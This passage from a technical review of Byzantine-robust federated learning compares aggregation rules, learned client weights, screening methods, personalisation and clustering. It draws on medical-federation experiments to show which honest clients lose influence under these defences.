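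On the uneven split, a tolerance of four gave better accuracy with four attackers than with none, although the worst-case bound suggests the opposite. This is probably because the server drops eight values per parameter in both cases, and when four of them are noise, it loses only four honest values instead of eight. Values from attackers that stay within the honest spread, as in ALIE, would not replace honest values among those dropped in this way.

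One way to reduce a defence's drawbacks is to drop it late in training. Nanjing University's *ICML 2025 Accepted Papers* (2025), an announcement from the department of Yang and colleagues, recommends robust aggregation for most of training and plain averaging near convergence if the cluster is healthy. This suits a company that can inspect its own machines for faults. In a federation of strangers, however, an attacker could behave honestly until the switch and then set the average to any value.

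Some defences are designed to avoid this loss of accuracy. *Do We Really Need to Design New Byzantine-robust Aggregation Rules?* (Fang, Nabavirazavi and colleagues, 2025) requires its method's test error to be comparable to that of averaging when no clients are malicious. The server adds copies of one client's update, chosen for being far from the extremes, before it applies the trimmed mean or the median. The copies lower the variance of the rule's inputs but do not make honest clients any more alike. A method may meet the accuracy goal on particular datasets, but the limit f̂/(n − f̂) means that no rule with a finite κ can guarantee it in general.

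### Weighting clients instead of rejecting them

A server could also avoid all-or-nothing decisions by giving doubtful clients a reduced weight. Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*, learn the weights during training. Their method, FedLAW, looks for the model θ and the weights w_i that together minimise

Σ w_i L_i(θ)

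The weights must add up to one, each must be between zero and a cap t, and at most s may be above zero. With t = 1/(n − f̂) and s = n − f̂, the server must exclude f̂ clients and weight the rest equally. A higher cap allows unequal weights.

Each training step takes two exchanges. Clients send their gradients, the server takes a trial step with the current weights, and clients return their losses and gradients at the trial model. The server then shifts weight towards clients whose losses are low and whose gradients agree with the combined update. It keeps the s largest weights and adjusts them to stay within the cap.

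Unequal weights can help when the clients left after filtering hold some classes far more often than others. Parsa and colleagues tested FedLAW with 200 clients, 40% of them Byzantine. On a moderately uneven split of CIFAR-10 with label flipping, it reached 70.5% accuracy, compared with 62.2% for Bulyan, the best alternative. On a more uneven split with inverted gradients, its lead over the best alternative was about 3 percentage points. Under the ALIE attack, it only matched the strongest alternatives.

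The two-world argument still applies to learned weights. In the nine-to-one example, suppose each client's loss is (θ − a)²/2, where a is the number it reported, and all ten weights are above zero (s = 10). The weighted loss is smallest when the tenth client has the least weight the cap allows, 1 − 9t.

| Cap t | Weight of the tenth client | Final model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 0.1056 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
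| 0.111 (1/9) | 0 | 0 |

The middle row is an improvement because 0.5 limits the excess loss to 0.125 whether or not the tenth client is honest, which a server that only accepts or rejects cannot achieve. But the weights are the same in both cases because the clients send the same gradients and losses. The answer depends on the cap, which the operator must choose in advance, like the tolerance.

The method also relies on losses that clients report themselves. An attacker can gain weight by reporting a loss of zero, and an honest client whose data are hard to fit gets less weight because its loss is high. The guarantee that Parsa and colleagues prove allows for dishonest clients, but it is weak. For 200 clients, 20 of them Byzantine, the heterogeneity terms alone permit a bias of about 12 standard deviations of the honest gradients, compared with √(20/160), or about 0.35, for a trimmed mean.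 The experiments suggest that the bound is far too pessimistic, but there is no theoretical reason yet to prefer learned weights to trimming.

### Setting the tolerance

To set the tolerance, an operator needs a believable estimate of how many clients may be Byzantine. Suppose there are 100 clients and the operator thinks each independently has a 5% chance of being Byzantine. A tolerance of five, the expected number, would be too low about 38% of the time, compared with about 1% for a tolerance of ten. But if five clients are in fact Byzantine, choosing ten raises the smallest possible κ from 0.056 to 0.118. This calculation is optimistic because one person may control many accounts, which makes a large group of attackers more likely than it would be if clients were independent.

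Allowing for too many attackers does more harm when honest updates differ more. In the experiments of Chen and colleagues, an operator with similar clients could have allowed for seven attackers among 16 with little harm, but one with very different clients could not. The server cannot measure this spread directly from the updates it receives during training, because attackers send some of them. It needs a sample of trusted clients that includes unusual ones.

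The operator must also decide how much worse it is to admit a Byzantine client than to discard an honest one. If it is c times as harmful, the server should discard a doubtful client when the probability that it is Byzantine exceeds 1/(1 + c). This threshold is 50% when the errors are equally bad, 10% when c = 9 and 1% when c = 99. The value of c depends on what attackers can do, and is lower if they can only change labels, the case in which Peng and colleagues found that plain averaging can beat robust rules. It also depends on who is harmed when the server discards an honest client, because average accuracy may hardly change while one hospital's patients get a much worse model.

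## Which honest clients lose influence, and what does it cost them?

Robust rules tend to reduce the influence of the honest clients whose updates lie farthest from the rest. These clients often hold rare data, but they are not always the smallest, and an average over all clients can hide what they lose. In the ten-client example, ignoring clients 1 and 2 when they are honest raises the average loss by only 0.5, but it raises the loss for each of them by 3.5 and lowers it for each ordinary honest client by 0.5.

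### Early evidence from rare images

*Attack of the Tails* (2020) includes an early experiment on which honest clients a defence leaves out. The paper is about backdoor attacks, which train a model to misclassify a few unusual inputs while it stays accurate on everything else. The attacker trained on CIFAR-10 images plus pictures of Southwest Airlines planes labelled "truck". In one test, the researchers also gave pictures of these planes to ten honest clients. Krum never selected an update from any of the ten. Multi-Krum occasionally did, but only when several of them took part in the same round.

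These rules treat a client with rare data as normal only when similar clients are sampled in the same round. The server sampled 10 of 200 clients per round. If it sampled them at random, two or more of the ten clients with rare planes would be included in only about 8% of rounds.

Another test measured what a rejected client loses. The researchers divided CIFAR-10 evenly at random among 90 clients and gave one honest client 588 extra, correctly labelled pictures of planes from another airline, WOW. They compared clients by dividing the lowest accuracy on any client's data by the highest, so a ratio of 1 means the model is equally accurate on every client's data. Krum kept the backdoor out, but it also rejected the client with the WOW planes. The model then recognised those planes poorly, and the ratio fell. Without a defence, the ratio was higher, but the backdoor succeeded. An ordinary client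 lost little when Krum rejected it, because the selected client held the same kind of data, whereas no other client had pictures of the WOW planes.

Later work also found unfairness between demographic groups. Touat and Bouchenak (2023), in *Towards Robust and Bias-free Federated Learning*, observed it when a server used robust rules on tabular data. *On the Hidden Costs of Fairness in Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Federated Learning* reports a similar result for six robust methods on three image datasets, in networks where clients exchange models without a server. All six were less fair to groups than weighted averaging, even without an attack.

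### Three small medical federations

Adnan Malkani's *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* gives the most detailed account of who loses influence. It compares plain averaging with seven robust rules in 54,214 training runs on data from real medical institutions.

| Federation | Clients | Largest share of the data | Smallest share | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 4 hospitals | Cleveland, 40.9% | Switzerland, 6.2% | Accuracy |
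| Breast cancer | 6 regions | Northeast, 28.6% | Canada, 4.6% | C-index |
| Skin lesions | 6 centres | Centre 0, 53.4% | Centre 5, 1.9% | Balanced accuracy |

The C-index is the share of comparable pairs of patients that the model ranks in the right order of survival. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy for each diagnosis, so rare diagnoses count as much as common ones.

With so few clients, some defences are unavailable and others become identical. To tolerate f attackers, Krum and Multi-Krum need at least 2f + 3 clients, which is five for a single attacker. Bulyan needs at least 4f + 3, which is seven for a single attacker.

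| Rule | 4 clients, 1 attacker | 6 clients, 1 attacker | 6 clients, 2 attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum and Multi-Krum | Invalid | Valid | Invalid |
| Bulyan | Invalid | Invalid | Invalid |
| Trimmed mean | Same as the median | Valid | Same as the median |
| Median, geometric median, centred clipping | Valid | Valid | Valid |

The trimmed mean becomes the median when it is set to tolerate as many attackers as it can, which is one among four clients or two among six. *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026) notes this for a federation of four clients. No robust rule works against two attackers among four clients.

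### Distance matters more than size

Malkani identifies which clients lose influence by their relative influence, which is a client's effective share of the aggregate divided by its nominal share. The nominal share is 1/n if all clients count equally, or the client's share of the data if the server weights clients by size. A value below 1 means the aggregation rule gives the client less weight than its nominal share. In a federation of six clients with equal weights, a relative influence of 0.48 corresponds to 8% of the aggregate instead of 17%.

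The table shows the client with the least relative influence when nobody attacks, all clients count equally and the server allows for one attacker.

| Rule | Heart disease | Breast cancer | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | Switzerland, 0.49 | South, 0.64 | Centre 0, 0.48 |
| Trimmed mean | Switzerland, 0.49 | South, 0.80 | Centre 0, 0.63 |
| Geometric median | Switzerland, 0.66 | West, 0.40 | Centre 0, 0.43 |
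| Centred clipping | Switzerland, 0.64 | West, 0.87 | Centre 0, 0.83 |
| Krum | Invalid | South, 0.00 | Centre 0, 0.00 |
| Multi-Krum | Invalid | West, 0.58 | Centre 3, 0.00 |

Switzerland is the smallest of the four hospitals in its dataset, with 30 patients in the training data. But West and South are the second and third largest of the six regions, and centre 0 has more images than the other five centres together. Under the first four rules, hospitals had less influence the further their updates were from the consensus, with rank correlations from −0.49 to −1.00. On the two cancer datasets, the larger institutions happened to send the more distant updates, so influence also tended to fall with size, with correlations between −0.35 and −0.77. With only six clients, a rank correlation must reach about 0.89 in absolute value to be significant at the 5% level, so the link with size is only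 suggestive. The results do show that a robust rule does not always reduce the smallest client's influence the most.

A client can lose influence without getting a worse model. The next table compares average accuracy across the federation with accuracy at the worst-served hospital, again without attackers or weights.

| Rule | Heart disease, average | Heart disease, worst hospital | Skin lesions, average | Skin lesions, worst centre |
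|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 70.9% | 66.6% | 49.6% | 43.8% |
| Median | 72.8% | 69.8% | 44.3% | 37.1% |
| Geometric median | 70.1% | 65.8% | 44.2% | 37.8% |
| Centred clipping | 73.4% | 70.7% | 49.4% | 43.5% |

On the heart data, the median halved Switzerland's influence, but the worst-served hospital did better than under plain averaging. On the skin data, the worst-served centre did almost 7 percentage points worse under the median. Some clients gained from the defence. The geometric median gave centre 5, the smallest, about 1.7 times its nominal influence, and accuracy there rose from 76.6% to 91.3%.

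Krum shifted influence the most. On the breast-cancer data, it chose the update from Canada, a client with 40 patients, in about 73% of rounds, which is 4.4 times Canada's nominal share of one sixth. The C-index fell from 82.0% to 69.0%.

Centred clipping did honest clients almost no harm, but Malkani set the clipping radius under favourable conditions. He started from the median distance of honest updates, which a server under attack cannot measure directly, and checked alternatives on validation data.

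Malkani took the models trained without one hospital and tested them on that hospital's own patients. The results indicate how much accuracy a hospital could lose if it were excluded completely. The largest drops under any rule, compared with when the hospital took part, were 34.4 percentage points on the heart data and 42.0 points on the skin data. However, an excluded hospital could still train a model on its own data.

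### When one hospital holds more than half the data

Servers often weight clients by the size of their datasets, because larger datasets give less noisy updates. In the heart federation, weighting by size raised the accuracy of plain averaging from 70.9% to 74.3%, but the worst-served hospital's accuracy fell from 66.6% to 63.0%. Combining such weights with a median can give one client complete control.

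A weighted median sorts the values of each parameter and returns the one at which the cumulative weight reaches one half. In the skin federation, centre 0 has 53.4% of the weight, so the median is centre 0's value for every parameter. The weighted geometric median behaves in nearly the same way. Each client pulls the result towards its own update with a force equal to its weight, and the other five centres' combined pull of 46.6% cannot move it away from centre 0. Centre 0's relative influence was 1.87, or 1/0.534, and every other centre's was at most 0.01.

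Accuracy fell for patients at the other centres even though every centre was honest. At centre 1 it fell from 74.3% under weighted averaging to 43.1% under the weighted median, and at centre 4 from 48.8% to 33.5%. The five smaller centres' data made almost no difference to the model, since each centre lost at most 0.7 points when it left the federation. When centre 0 turned Byzantine, the weighted median adopted its malicious update in full, and balanced accuracy dropped to about 12%, close to random guessing.

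A client can lose all its influence even when no other client holds a majority of the weight. In the heart federation, Cleveland has 40.9% of the weight, Hungary 35.4%, the US Veterans Affairs (VA) hospital 17.5% and Switzerland 6.2%. Any two of the first three hold more than half the weight together, but none of them does alone or with Switzerland. The weighted median is therefore always the middle value of those three. Switzerland can never affect a parameter, whatever its data, and its measured influence was exactly zero. The worst-served hospital's accuracy was 58.8% under the weighted median, about 4 points lower than under weighted averaging.

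Malkani recommends filtering updates with equal weights and only then weighting them by size, as a weighted trimmed mean can do. The study assumes that hospitals report their true sizes, but a Byzantine hospital could gain control by claiming more patients than it has.

### Separating lost data from attack damage

An attack by a large hospital does harm in two ways. The hospital sends malicious updates, and its honest data disappear from training. To separate the two effects, Malkani added a control run in which the hospital is absent and nobody attacks. The remaining hospitals use the same batches of data as in the other runs, except when the attack draws random noise. The total change in accuracy is then

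attacked − clean = (control − clean) + (attacked − control)

The first difference measures the loss of honest data, and the second measures the damage from the attack. The table gives both in percentage points for the case where the largest client attacks.

| Rule | Heart: data loss | Heart: attack | Breast cancer: data loss | Breast cancer: attack | Skin: data loss | Skin: attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
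| Plain average | −8.2 | −7.2 | −3.8 | −18.8 | −10.6 | −8.5 |
| Median | −19.1 | +0.3 | −4.4 | −3.6 | −7.5 | −3.8 |
| Centred clipping | −19.0 | −1.2 | −3.7 | −8.7 | −10.4 | −2.9 |
| Weighted median | −4.5 | −4.3 | −4.7 | −7.9 | −11.4 | −25.1 |
| Weighted trimmed mean | −20.6 | +6.0 | −1.8 | −6.9 | −12.1 | −3.0 |

On the skin data, accuracy with the median falls by 11.3 points in total, but about two thirds of the fall comes from the missing images. Without the control run, the whole fall would look like a failure of the defence. The weighted median does fail, losing 25.1 points to the attack itself. Weighting also makes attacks worse when no client has a majority. Northeast holds only 28.6% of the breast-cancer data, but weighting more than doubles the damage it can do to the median, from 3.6 to 7.9 points.

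On the heart data, plain averaging loses 8.2 points without Cleveland but the median loses 19.1, so missing data cannot explain the median's whole loss. The control run still allows for one attacker, and with three hospitals left, the median keeps only one value per parameter. Part of the apparent data loss therefore comes from the defence itself, and that part grows as the federation shrinks. This may also explain why the weighted trimmed mean did 6 points better with Cleveland attacking than with Cleveland absent. The rule discards two values, and when an extreme malicious value is one of them, two honest values remain instead of one.

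On average across attackers and attacks, robust rules protected the two larger federations. Plain averaging lost 8.8 points on the breast-cancer data, compared with 1.5 to 2.9 for the robust rules, and 9.4 points on the skin data, compared with 2.2 to 5.5. On the heart data, which came from four hospitals, unweighted robust rules brought almost no benefit under attack, ending between 64.1% and 65.0% compared with 64.3% for plain averaging.

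### An attack that the average conceals

The control-run figures exclude ALIE, the attack that hides a small shift within the honest clients' spread. In federations this small, ALIE's usual formula gives a single attacker a shift of zero, so the attacker sends the average. Malkani therefore also ran a version with the shift fixed at one standard deviation.

On the heart data, this version of the attack reduced average accuracy less than any other attack. The worst-served honest hospital lost 0.3 points of accuracy with plain averaging, which is within the margin of error, but 9.5 with the median, 10.0 with the weighted median and 8.6 with the geometric median.

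A median can make such an attack worse. Suppose four hospitals would honestly send 1, 2, 3 and 6, and the third turns Byzantine. The average is 3 and the standard deviation is 1.87, so the attacker sends 1.13, one standard deviation below the average, instead of 3. The plain average falls by 0.47, from 3 to 2.53. The median falls by 0.93, from 2.5 to 1.57, which is twice as large a shift away from the hospital that sent 6.

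The same attack raised the C-index on the breast-cancer data by 7.4 points under Krum and by 1.0 to 2.9 points under every other rule, while the worst-served region lost between 2.9 and 8.8 points. But that test data include only 32 deaths, four of them in South, and Malkani does not treat the regional result as a finding. The heart data are also limited. Switzerland has 16 test patients, so a single patient changes its accuracy by about 6 points. All the models in the study are linear, including the skin classifier, which uses fixed image features. Large networks trained in full might distribute influence differently.

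### Screening clients that the model serves badly

When honest clients multiply their updates by their current losses, as in the earlier test of BOBA, a client that the model serves badly sends a long update, as an attacker might. A filter based on length will then tend to remove the clients that the system is meant to help.

Sun and colleagues measured how often this happens, with ten honest clients, four attackers and up to four rejections per round. The table shows the share of updates rejected from the 20% of honest clients with the highest losses, and from attackers. The ranges cover four datasets, with each dataset's results averaged over seven attacks.

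| Screening method | High-loss honest updates rejected | Byzantine updates rejected |
|---|---|---|
| H-nobs (rejects by length) | 22–36% | 61–69% |
| BOBA | 0–6% | 14–37% |
| FUSE | 0–10% | 86–100% |

If H-nobs always uses its four rejections, we can infer from its rejection rates for attackers that it removes 13% to 16% of all honest updates. It would then reject high-loss clients about twice as often as honest clients in general. Under the attack that harmed it most on MNIST, H-nobs rejected 92% of the high-loss clients' updates. BOBA rejects fewer of these clients' updates mainly because it rejects few updates of any kind.

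Sun and colleagues' method, FUSE, treats an honest update under label skew as a mixture of class gradients. The server computes one reference gradient per class from a small trusted dataset and finds the non-negative combination of these gradients that comes closest to each update. It first rejects updates whose combined class weights are implausibly large compared with the median client's. It then uses its remaining rejections on the updates that no combination fits well. An honest client with a high loss passes this second test because its update is longer but still points in a legitimate direction.

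FUSE also improved accuracy for the worst-off clients. On CIFAR-10, under the most damaging attack, the tenth of clients with the lowest accuracy reached 63.6%, compared with 30.5% for FLTrust, the next best method, which also relies on trusted data.

FUSE failed in one case, under ALIE on the AGNews articles, where it rejected none of the attackers' updates. Under the worst attack on that dataset, it rejected 68% of the high-loss honest updates. Allowing for too many attackers also reduced honest clients' influence. In a test on MNIST, the server kept allowing for four attackers as the true number fell to zero. Accuracy stayed stable, but the share of the honest clients' loss-based weight that survived screening fell from 84% to 61% in the worst case.

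The guarantees also depend on trusted data (FUSE used 20 labelled examples per class) and on the assumption of label skew. Like BOBA, FUSE may therefore reject an honest hospital with an unusual scanner, and the scanner may give that hospital a high loss.

### Is wrongful exclusion a harm in itself?

An excluded client can lose more than accuracy. *Fairness in Federated Learning* (Taik, Chehbouni and Farnadi, 2025), a review of 121 papers on fairness, lists further harms to honest clients that a server mistakes for attackers. These clients may suffer unjust damage to their reputation, lose payments and miss later projects. Others may lose trust and stop taking part. When the client is a hospital or a bank, much of the harm falls on its patients or customers, who had no say in the choice of defence.

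Taik and colleagues also object to protecting the system at the expense of the people it serves. Almost a third of the papers they reviewed reward clients according to their measured contribution, which penalises those whose data differ from the majority's. They are somewhat less critical of robustness researchers, who often acknowledge that a server can reject honest clients by mistake and sometimes include a way to correct the error.

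Defenders of strict screening can reply that an undetected attacker harms minority clients too. An attacker may even target them by making the model less fair while keeping its overall accuracy normal. *Fairis* (2026) argues that Krum, medians and trimmed means do not address such attacks, because these methods measure how far an update is from the others, not how fairly the resulting model treats people.

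This reply justifies screening only against attacks that the screen can catch. If attackers send enormous vectors, an undefended model fails for everyone, including minority clients, so excluding a few honest clients may be the lesser harm. Against a subtle attack on fairness, a stricter distance filter removes more unusual honest clients without reliably removing the attacker. With the ALIE variant on the heart data, the median increased the harm to the worst-served hospital. *Can Private Machine Learning Be Fair?* (2025) also finds that attacks on fairness can make a model unfair, as can three methods of robust training.

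Taik and colleagues ask developers to consider whether excluding a legitimate client does more harm than risking an undetected attacker. The earlier threshold rule expresses this comparison as a single number, c, the harm of admitting an attacker relative to that of excluding an honest client. With c = 9, about nine in ten of the clients that the server discards close to the threshold are honest. But c doesn't account for which honest clients are discarded. The mistakes may be acceptable if they fall on different clients each round, but they are much harder to justify if they exclude the same hospital every time because its patients are unusual.

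The harm to an honest client also depends on the kind of defence. A rule that flags a client as malicious can damage that client's reputation. A median does not label any client, but a hospital whose influence it cuts to zero may never find out and so cannot object. Malkani recommends monitoring accuracy at each hospital, which would at least reveal a loss that the average hides. The harm from wrongful exclusion also depends on whether the shared model is the only one the client can use. Methods such as Ditto give each client a personal model as well.

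## Do personal or grouped models resolve the conflict?

Personal and grouped models reduce the conflict but do not remove it. The two-world argument assumes a single model for everyone. If each client in the ten-client example instead uses the model it prefers, θ = 4 or θ = 0, every honest client gets its lowest possible loss, and nobody needs to identify the attackers.

But clients that can do this don't need federated learning. Real clients join a federation because they have too few examples to train a good model alone. To benefit from other clients' data, they must rely on updates that may be malicious. They can limit this reliance by tying a personal model loosely to a shared one, training only with similar clients, or sharing only part of the model.

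### Tying a personal model to a shared one

Li, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Ditto*, let the server train a shared model θ* in the usual way. Each client i also trains a personal model θ_i, which minimises

L_i(θ_i) + (λ/2) · ‖θ_i − θ*‖²

The larger the penalty λ, the closer the client's model stays to the shared model θ*. With λ = 0 the client trains alone, and with a very large λ it ends up using θ*.

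Suppose the server takes a median and gets θ* = 0. Client 1, whose loss is (θ − 4)²/2, gets the personal model 4/(1 + λ). With λ = 1 this model is 2, and the client's loss is 2 instead of 8. With λ = 0.1 the model is 3.64 and the loss is 0.07.

The penalty reduces how much an attack on the shared model affects the personal models, but it doesn't cap the effect. In this example, the shared model has a weight of λ/(1 + λ) in each personal model, or 1/11 when λ = 0.1. An attacker that moves θ* by 1,000 therefore moves every personal model by about 91.

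Li and colleagues derived the best λ for a simple estimation problem. The honest clients' true parameters vary around a common value with variance V. Each client has m measurements of its own parameter, with noise variance σ², and the server takes a plain average. Byzantine clients differ from honest ones only in that their parameters vary more, with variance V_a. The honest clients' expected error is smallest when

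λ = (σ²/m) · n / (nV + (f/(n − 1)) · (V_a − V))

The table applies this to ten clients with σ²/m = 8 and V = 3.

| Byzantine clients | V_a | Best λ | Weight of the shared model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 2.67 | 73% |
| 2 | 300 | 0.83 | 45% |
| 2 | 30,000 | 0.012 | 1% |

Clients should rely less on the shared model when they have more data of their own, when they differ more from one another, or when attackers send more extreme updates. The λ that minimises error also minimises its variation between honest clients, so there is no trade-off between accuracy and fairness here. The formula extends to linear regression if the clients' losses all have the same curvature in every direction.

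These attackers are much weaker than the usual Byzantine clients because their parameters scatter at random around the honest clients' common value, so they do not push the average in a chosen direction. The analysis also restricts each client to its own estimate and the average of everyone else's. A server that sees each value separately could discard the most extreme ones, so the formula is optimal only among methods that use an undefended average.

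In experiments, Li and colleagues combined Ditto with plain averaging. The table shows the average accuracy for honest clients on FEMNIST.

| Attack | Byzantine share | Shared model | Training alone | Ditto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 80.4% | 62.8% | 83.4% |
| Wrong labels | 50% | 72.7% | 62.7% | 76.2% |
| Wrong labels | 80% | 57.4% | 60.7% | 67.2% |
| Scaled-up malicious updates | 20% | 31.4% | 62.0% | 61.3% |

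Ditto did better than training alone even when 80% of clients had wrong labels. No single-model method has a guarantee against a Byzantine majority, but a client with a personal model can always rely on its own data. When attackers scaled up their updates, Ditto did slightly worse than training alone. Robust aggregation can help. In a separate comparison under the same attack, clipping the updates raised Ditto's accuracy from 65.0% to 67.2%.

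The tests favoured Ditto in two ways. First, clients used validation data to choose λ from a range that depended on whether the attack was strong, and Li and colleagues assumed that clients could tell which case they faced. Second, the attacks (wrong labels, random updates and scaled-up updates) were crude compared with ALIE or mimic.

### How much should a client rely on the others?

Allouah, El Mrini and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Personalization in Federated Learning to Mitigate Adversarial Clients*, allow attackers to send anything and use a robust rule to contain them. Each honest client i tries to minimise

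(1 − w) · L_i(θ) + w · L_H(θ)

where L_H is the honest average loss. The weight w runs from 0, where the client trains alone, to 1, where it collaborates fully. The client cannot compute the gradient of L_H, so it uses a robust aggregate of everyone's gradients instead.

Estimating a mean shows how a client must weigh its own average against the server's estimate. In World 1 of the ten-client example, two honest clients have a true mean of 4, six have a true mean of 0, and two clients are Byzantine. Each honest client has ten measurements with a variance of 80, so its own average has an expected squared error of 80/10 = 8. The server combines all ten averages with a trimmed mean, for which κ = 1/3. A client that relies entirely on the server's estimate faces three errors.

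| Source of squared error | Ordinary client | Unusual client |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling error of the honest average | 1 | 1 |
| Attack error, at most κ times the variance of the honest clients' averages | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Bias, because the client's true mean is not the honest mean of 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Total | 5.3 | 13.3 |

An ordinary client does better with the server's estimate than with its own, and an unusual client does worse. Both do better still with a mixture. If the client gives the server's estimate a weight of w, the three errors add up to

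8 − 14w + (10.33 + b²) · w²

where b² is the squared bias. The ordinary client's best weight is 0.62, which gives an error of 3.7. The unusual client's best weight is 0.36, which gives 5.5. (The bound that Allouah and colleagues prove is three times this sum, because the errors may reinforce one another, but this doesn't change the best weight.) Personalisation thus helps both clients, but it helps the unusual one less.

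With a hundred times as much data per client, the best weights fall to 0.03 and 0.007, so collaboration hardly matters. With the original amount of data and no heterogeneity, the best weight is 1/(1 + κ) = 0.75 rather than 1, because attackers can still hide in the sampling noise.

A client cannot calculate its best weight exactly because the bias depends on the mean it is trying to estimate. It can compare several weights on validation data, but the clients that most need help have the least data to spare. Still, in a simulation with 600 clients, 150 of which flipped the signs of their estimates, the best weight gave half the error of a client's own estimate.

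Allouah and colleagues extend the argument to binary classification, with strongly convex losses and a constant limit G² on the honest variance. After many rounds, a client's excess loss on new data is, with high probability, at most

5Lw²κG²/μ² + 2wΦ + 4c · √((1 − w + w/(n − f))²/m + w²/(m(n − f)))

Here m is the number of examples per client, and c grows with the complexity of the model. Φ bounds how much any model's expected loss can differ between the client's own data and the honest clients' combined data. The attack error comes from the κG² term. It is proportional to w², so halving w cuts it by three quarters. The square-root term is the sampling error, which falls from 1/√m at w = 0 to about 1/√(m(n − f)) at w = 1.

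If we ignore constants and logarithmic factors and assume many clients, the bound is lowest at

w ≈ (√(P/m) − Φ) / ((f/n) · G²)

or at 0 or 1 if the formula falls outside that range. P is the pseudo-dimension, a measure of how many different patterns the model can fit. With P = 100 and m = 10,000, the square root is 0.1. A client should then train alone if Φ exceeds 0.1, even when nobody attacks. If Φ is 0.05 and G² is 1, the client should collaborate fully as long as no more than 5% of clients are Byzantine, but with 20% its best weight drops to 0.25.

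The formula minimises an upper bound, so it does not prove that training alone is best in these cases. It is also of little use for large neural networks, whose complexity usually exceeds the number of examples a client holds. In experiments with 20 clients on MNIST and a dataset of phishing websites, full collaboration ended below 50% accuracy when nine clients flipped the signs of their gradients. With three or six attackers and little data per client, an intermediate weight gave the best results on MNIST.

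The method requires a lot of computation because each client trains its own model and needs every other client's gradient at that model. With 100 clients, this takes 9,900 gradients per round instead of 100.

### One model for each group

If clients fall into distinct groups, such as users who speak different languages, each group can train its own model. *Robust Federated Learning in a Heterogeneous Environment* (Ghosh, Hong and colleagues, 2019) does this in three steps.

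1. Each client trains a model alone and sends it to the server.
2. The server sorts these models into groups.
3. The clients in each group train a joint model, and the server combines their updates with a robust rule such as the trimmed mean.

The theory assumes that honest clients in the same group draw their data from one distribution, and that the best models of different groups are at least a distance R apart. If each client has enough data, its own model is close to its group's best model, and the server can separate the groups by distance alone. With less data, the server uses a robust form of k-means clustering. The server assigns each model to the nearest group centre, recomputes each centre from the models close to the group's geometric median, and repeats. This method needs a good initial guess of the groups.

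Clustered Federated Learning, which Sattler, Müller and Samek proposed in 2020, starts from a shared model instead. The server trains that model to its optimum, splits the clients into two groups by their gradients there, and repeats the procedure within each group. In the ten-client example, the shared optimum is 0.8. The gradient there is −3.2 for clients 1 and 2 and 0.8 for the others, which clearly separates the two groups.

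Noise can cause a wrong split, which the server never reconsiders. In an example adapted from *Provably Personalized and Robust Federated Learning* (Werner, He and colleagues, 2023), client 1 has the gradient θ and client 2 has θ − 1/2. Client 3 belongs with client 2, but its noisy gradient is θ or θ − 1 with equal probability. At the shared optimum, θ = 1/3, client 3's gradient matches client 1's half the time. When they match, the server groups clients 1 and 3 together and never trains clients 2 and 3 together again.

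Werner and colleagues avoid this by regrouping in every round. Each client sends its model to all the others and receives the gradients they compute at that model. The client starts with its own gradient v, replaces every gradient farther than a distance r from v with v, and averages the results to get a new v. After several passes, v approaches the average of the gradients within r of it.

The experiments compared methods on MNIST with 300 clients in four equal groups and no attackers. In one test, each group's images had a different rotation. In the other, the groups labeled the same digits differently.

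| Method | Rotated images | Different labels |
|---|---|---|
| One shared model | 46.6% | 22.2% |
| Ditto | 62.0% | 61.7% |
| Training alone | 71.3% | 75.2% |
| Werner and colleagues' method | 75.4% | 77.0% |
| Training in the true groups | 84.7% | 85.1% |

Ditto did worse than training alone, probably because it tied clients to a shared model that suited none of them. Regrouping beat training alone by only 2 to 4 percentage points, while knowing the true groups would have added 10 to 13. Even without attackers, much of the potential gain depends on finding the right groups.

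The theoretical guarantee requires the gradients of different groups to differ by at least on the order of σ/p, where p is the group's share of all clients. Smaller groups must therefore differ more before their members can reliably find one another. Ignoring constants, the required difference is 2σ for a group of 50 among 100 clients and 12.5σ for a group of eight. The guarantee also assumes that all clients in a group share the same optima, so G² is zero within each group.

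The share of Byzantine clients can be at most on the order of p. Attackers do the most damage just inside the radius, which the method widens as the groups move apart. There they add a squared error of order (f/n) · σΔ, where Δ is the separation between groups. At the smallest separation allowed, this equals (f/M) · σ² for a group of M honest clients, so ten attackers add 0.2σ² in a group of 50 and 1.25σ² in a group of eight. By this estimate, the eight clients would do better to train alone, because a client's own gradient has a squared error of only σ².

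### Ten attackers in a group of eight

Suppose 100 clients include ten attackers and an honest group of eight with unusual data. The attackers are only 10% of the federation, but if they all join the small group, they make up 10 of its 18 members, or 56%. The guarantee of Ghosh and colleagues requires attackers to make up less than half of every group. Attackers that know roughly what data the group holds can join it by submitting a model trained on similar data. They can then send anything, and no robust rule can limit their effect.

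For a group of M honest clients joined by all f attackers, the smallest possible κ is f/(M − f). The table lists this minimum for ten attackers.

| Honest clients in the group | Byzantine share if all ten join | Smallest possible κ |
|---|---|---|
| 82 | 11% | 0.14 |
| 30 | 25% | 0.5 |
| 15 | 40% | 2 |
| 11 | 48% | 10 |
| 8 | 56% | no guarantee |

An operator who expects 10% of each group to be Byzantine would allow for four attackers in a group of 40, but all ten attackers could be in that group. Underestimating the number can make the error arbitrarily large, but allowing for all ten in every group weakens the guarantee. By the lower bound of Chen and colleagues, the rule's κ is then at least 0.5 in a group of 30 honest clients, whether or not any attackers join.

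But grouping reduces the heterogeneity that κ multiplies. Suppose ten honest clients prefer the models 0, 1, ..., 9, respectively, and each loss has curvature 1. The variance of their gradients is 8.25. If the server trains one model for clients 0 to 4 and another for clients 5 to 9, the variance within each group is 2. The table compares the error floor κG² for a single model with the floor in a group that all the attackers join, using the smallest possible κ.

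| Byzantine clients | One model | Two groups |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 5.5 | 8.0 |
| 5 | 8.3 | no guarantee |

Grouping lowers the attack error when attackers are few and raises it when they are many. The example also assumes the server has the right groups. The clients here differ gradually, with no gap between 4 and 5, so neither Ghosh's nor Werner's clustering guarantee would apply.

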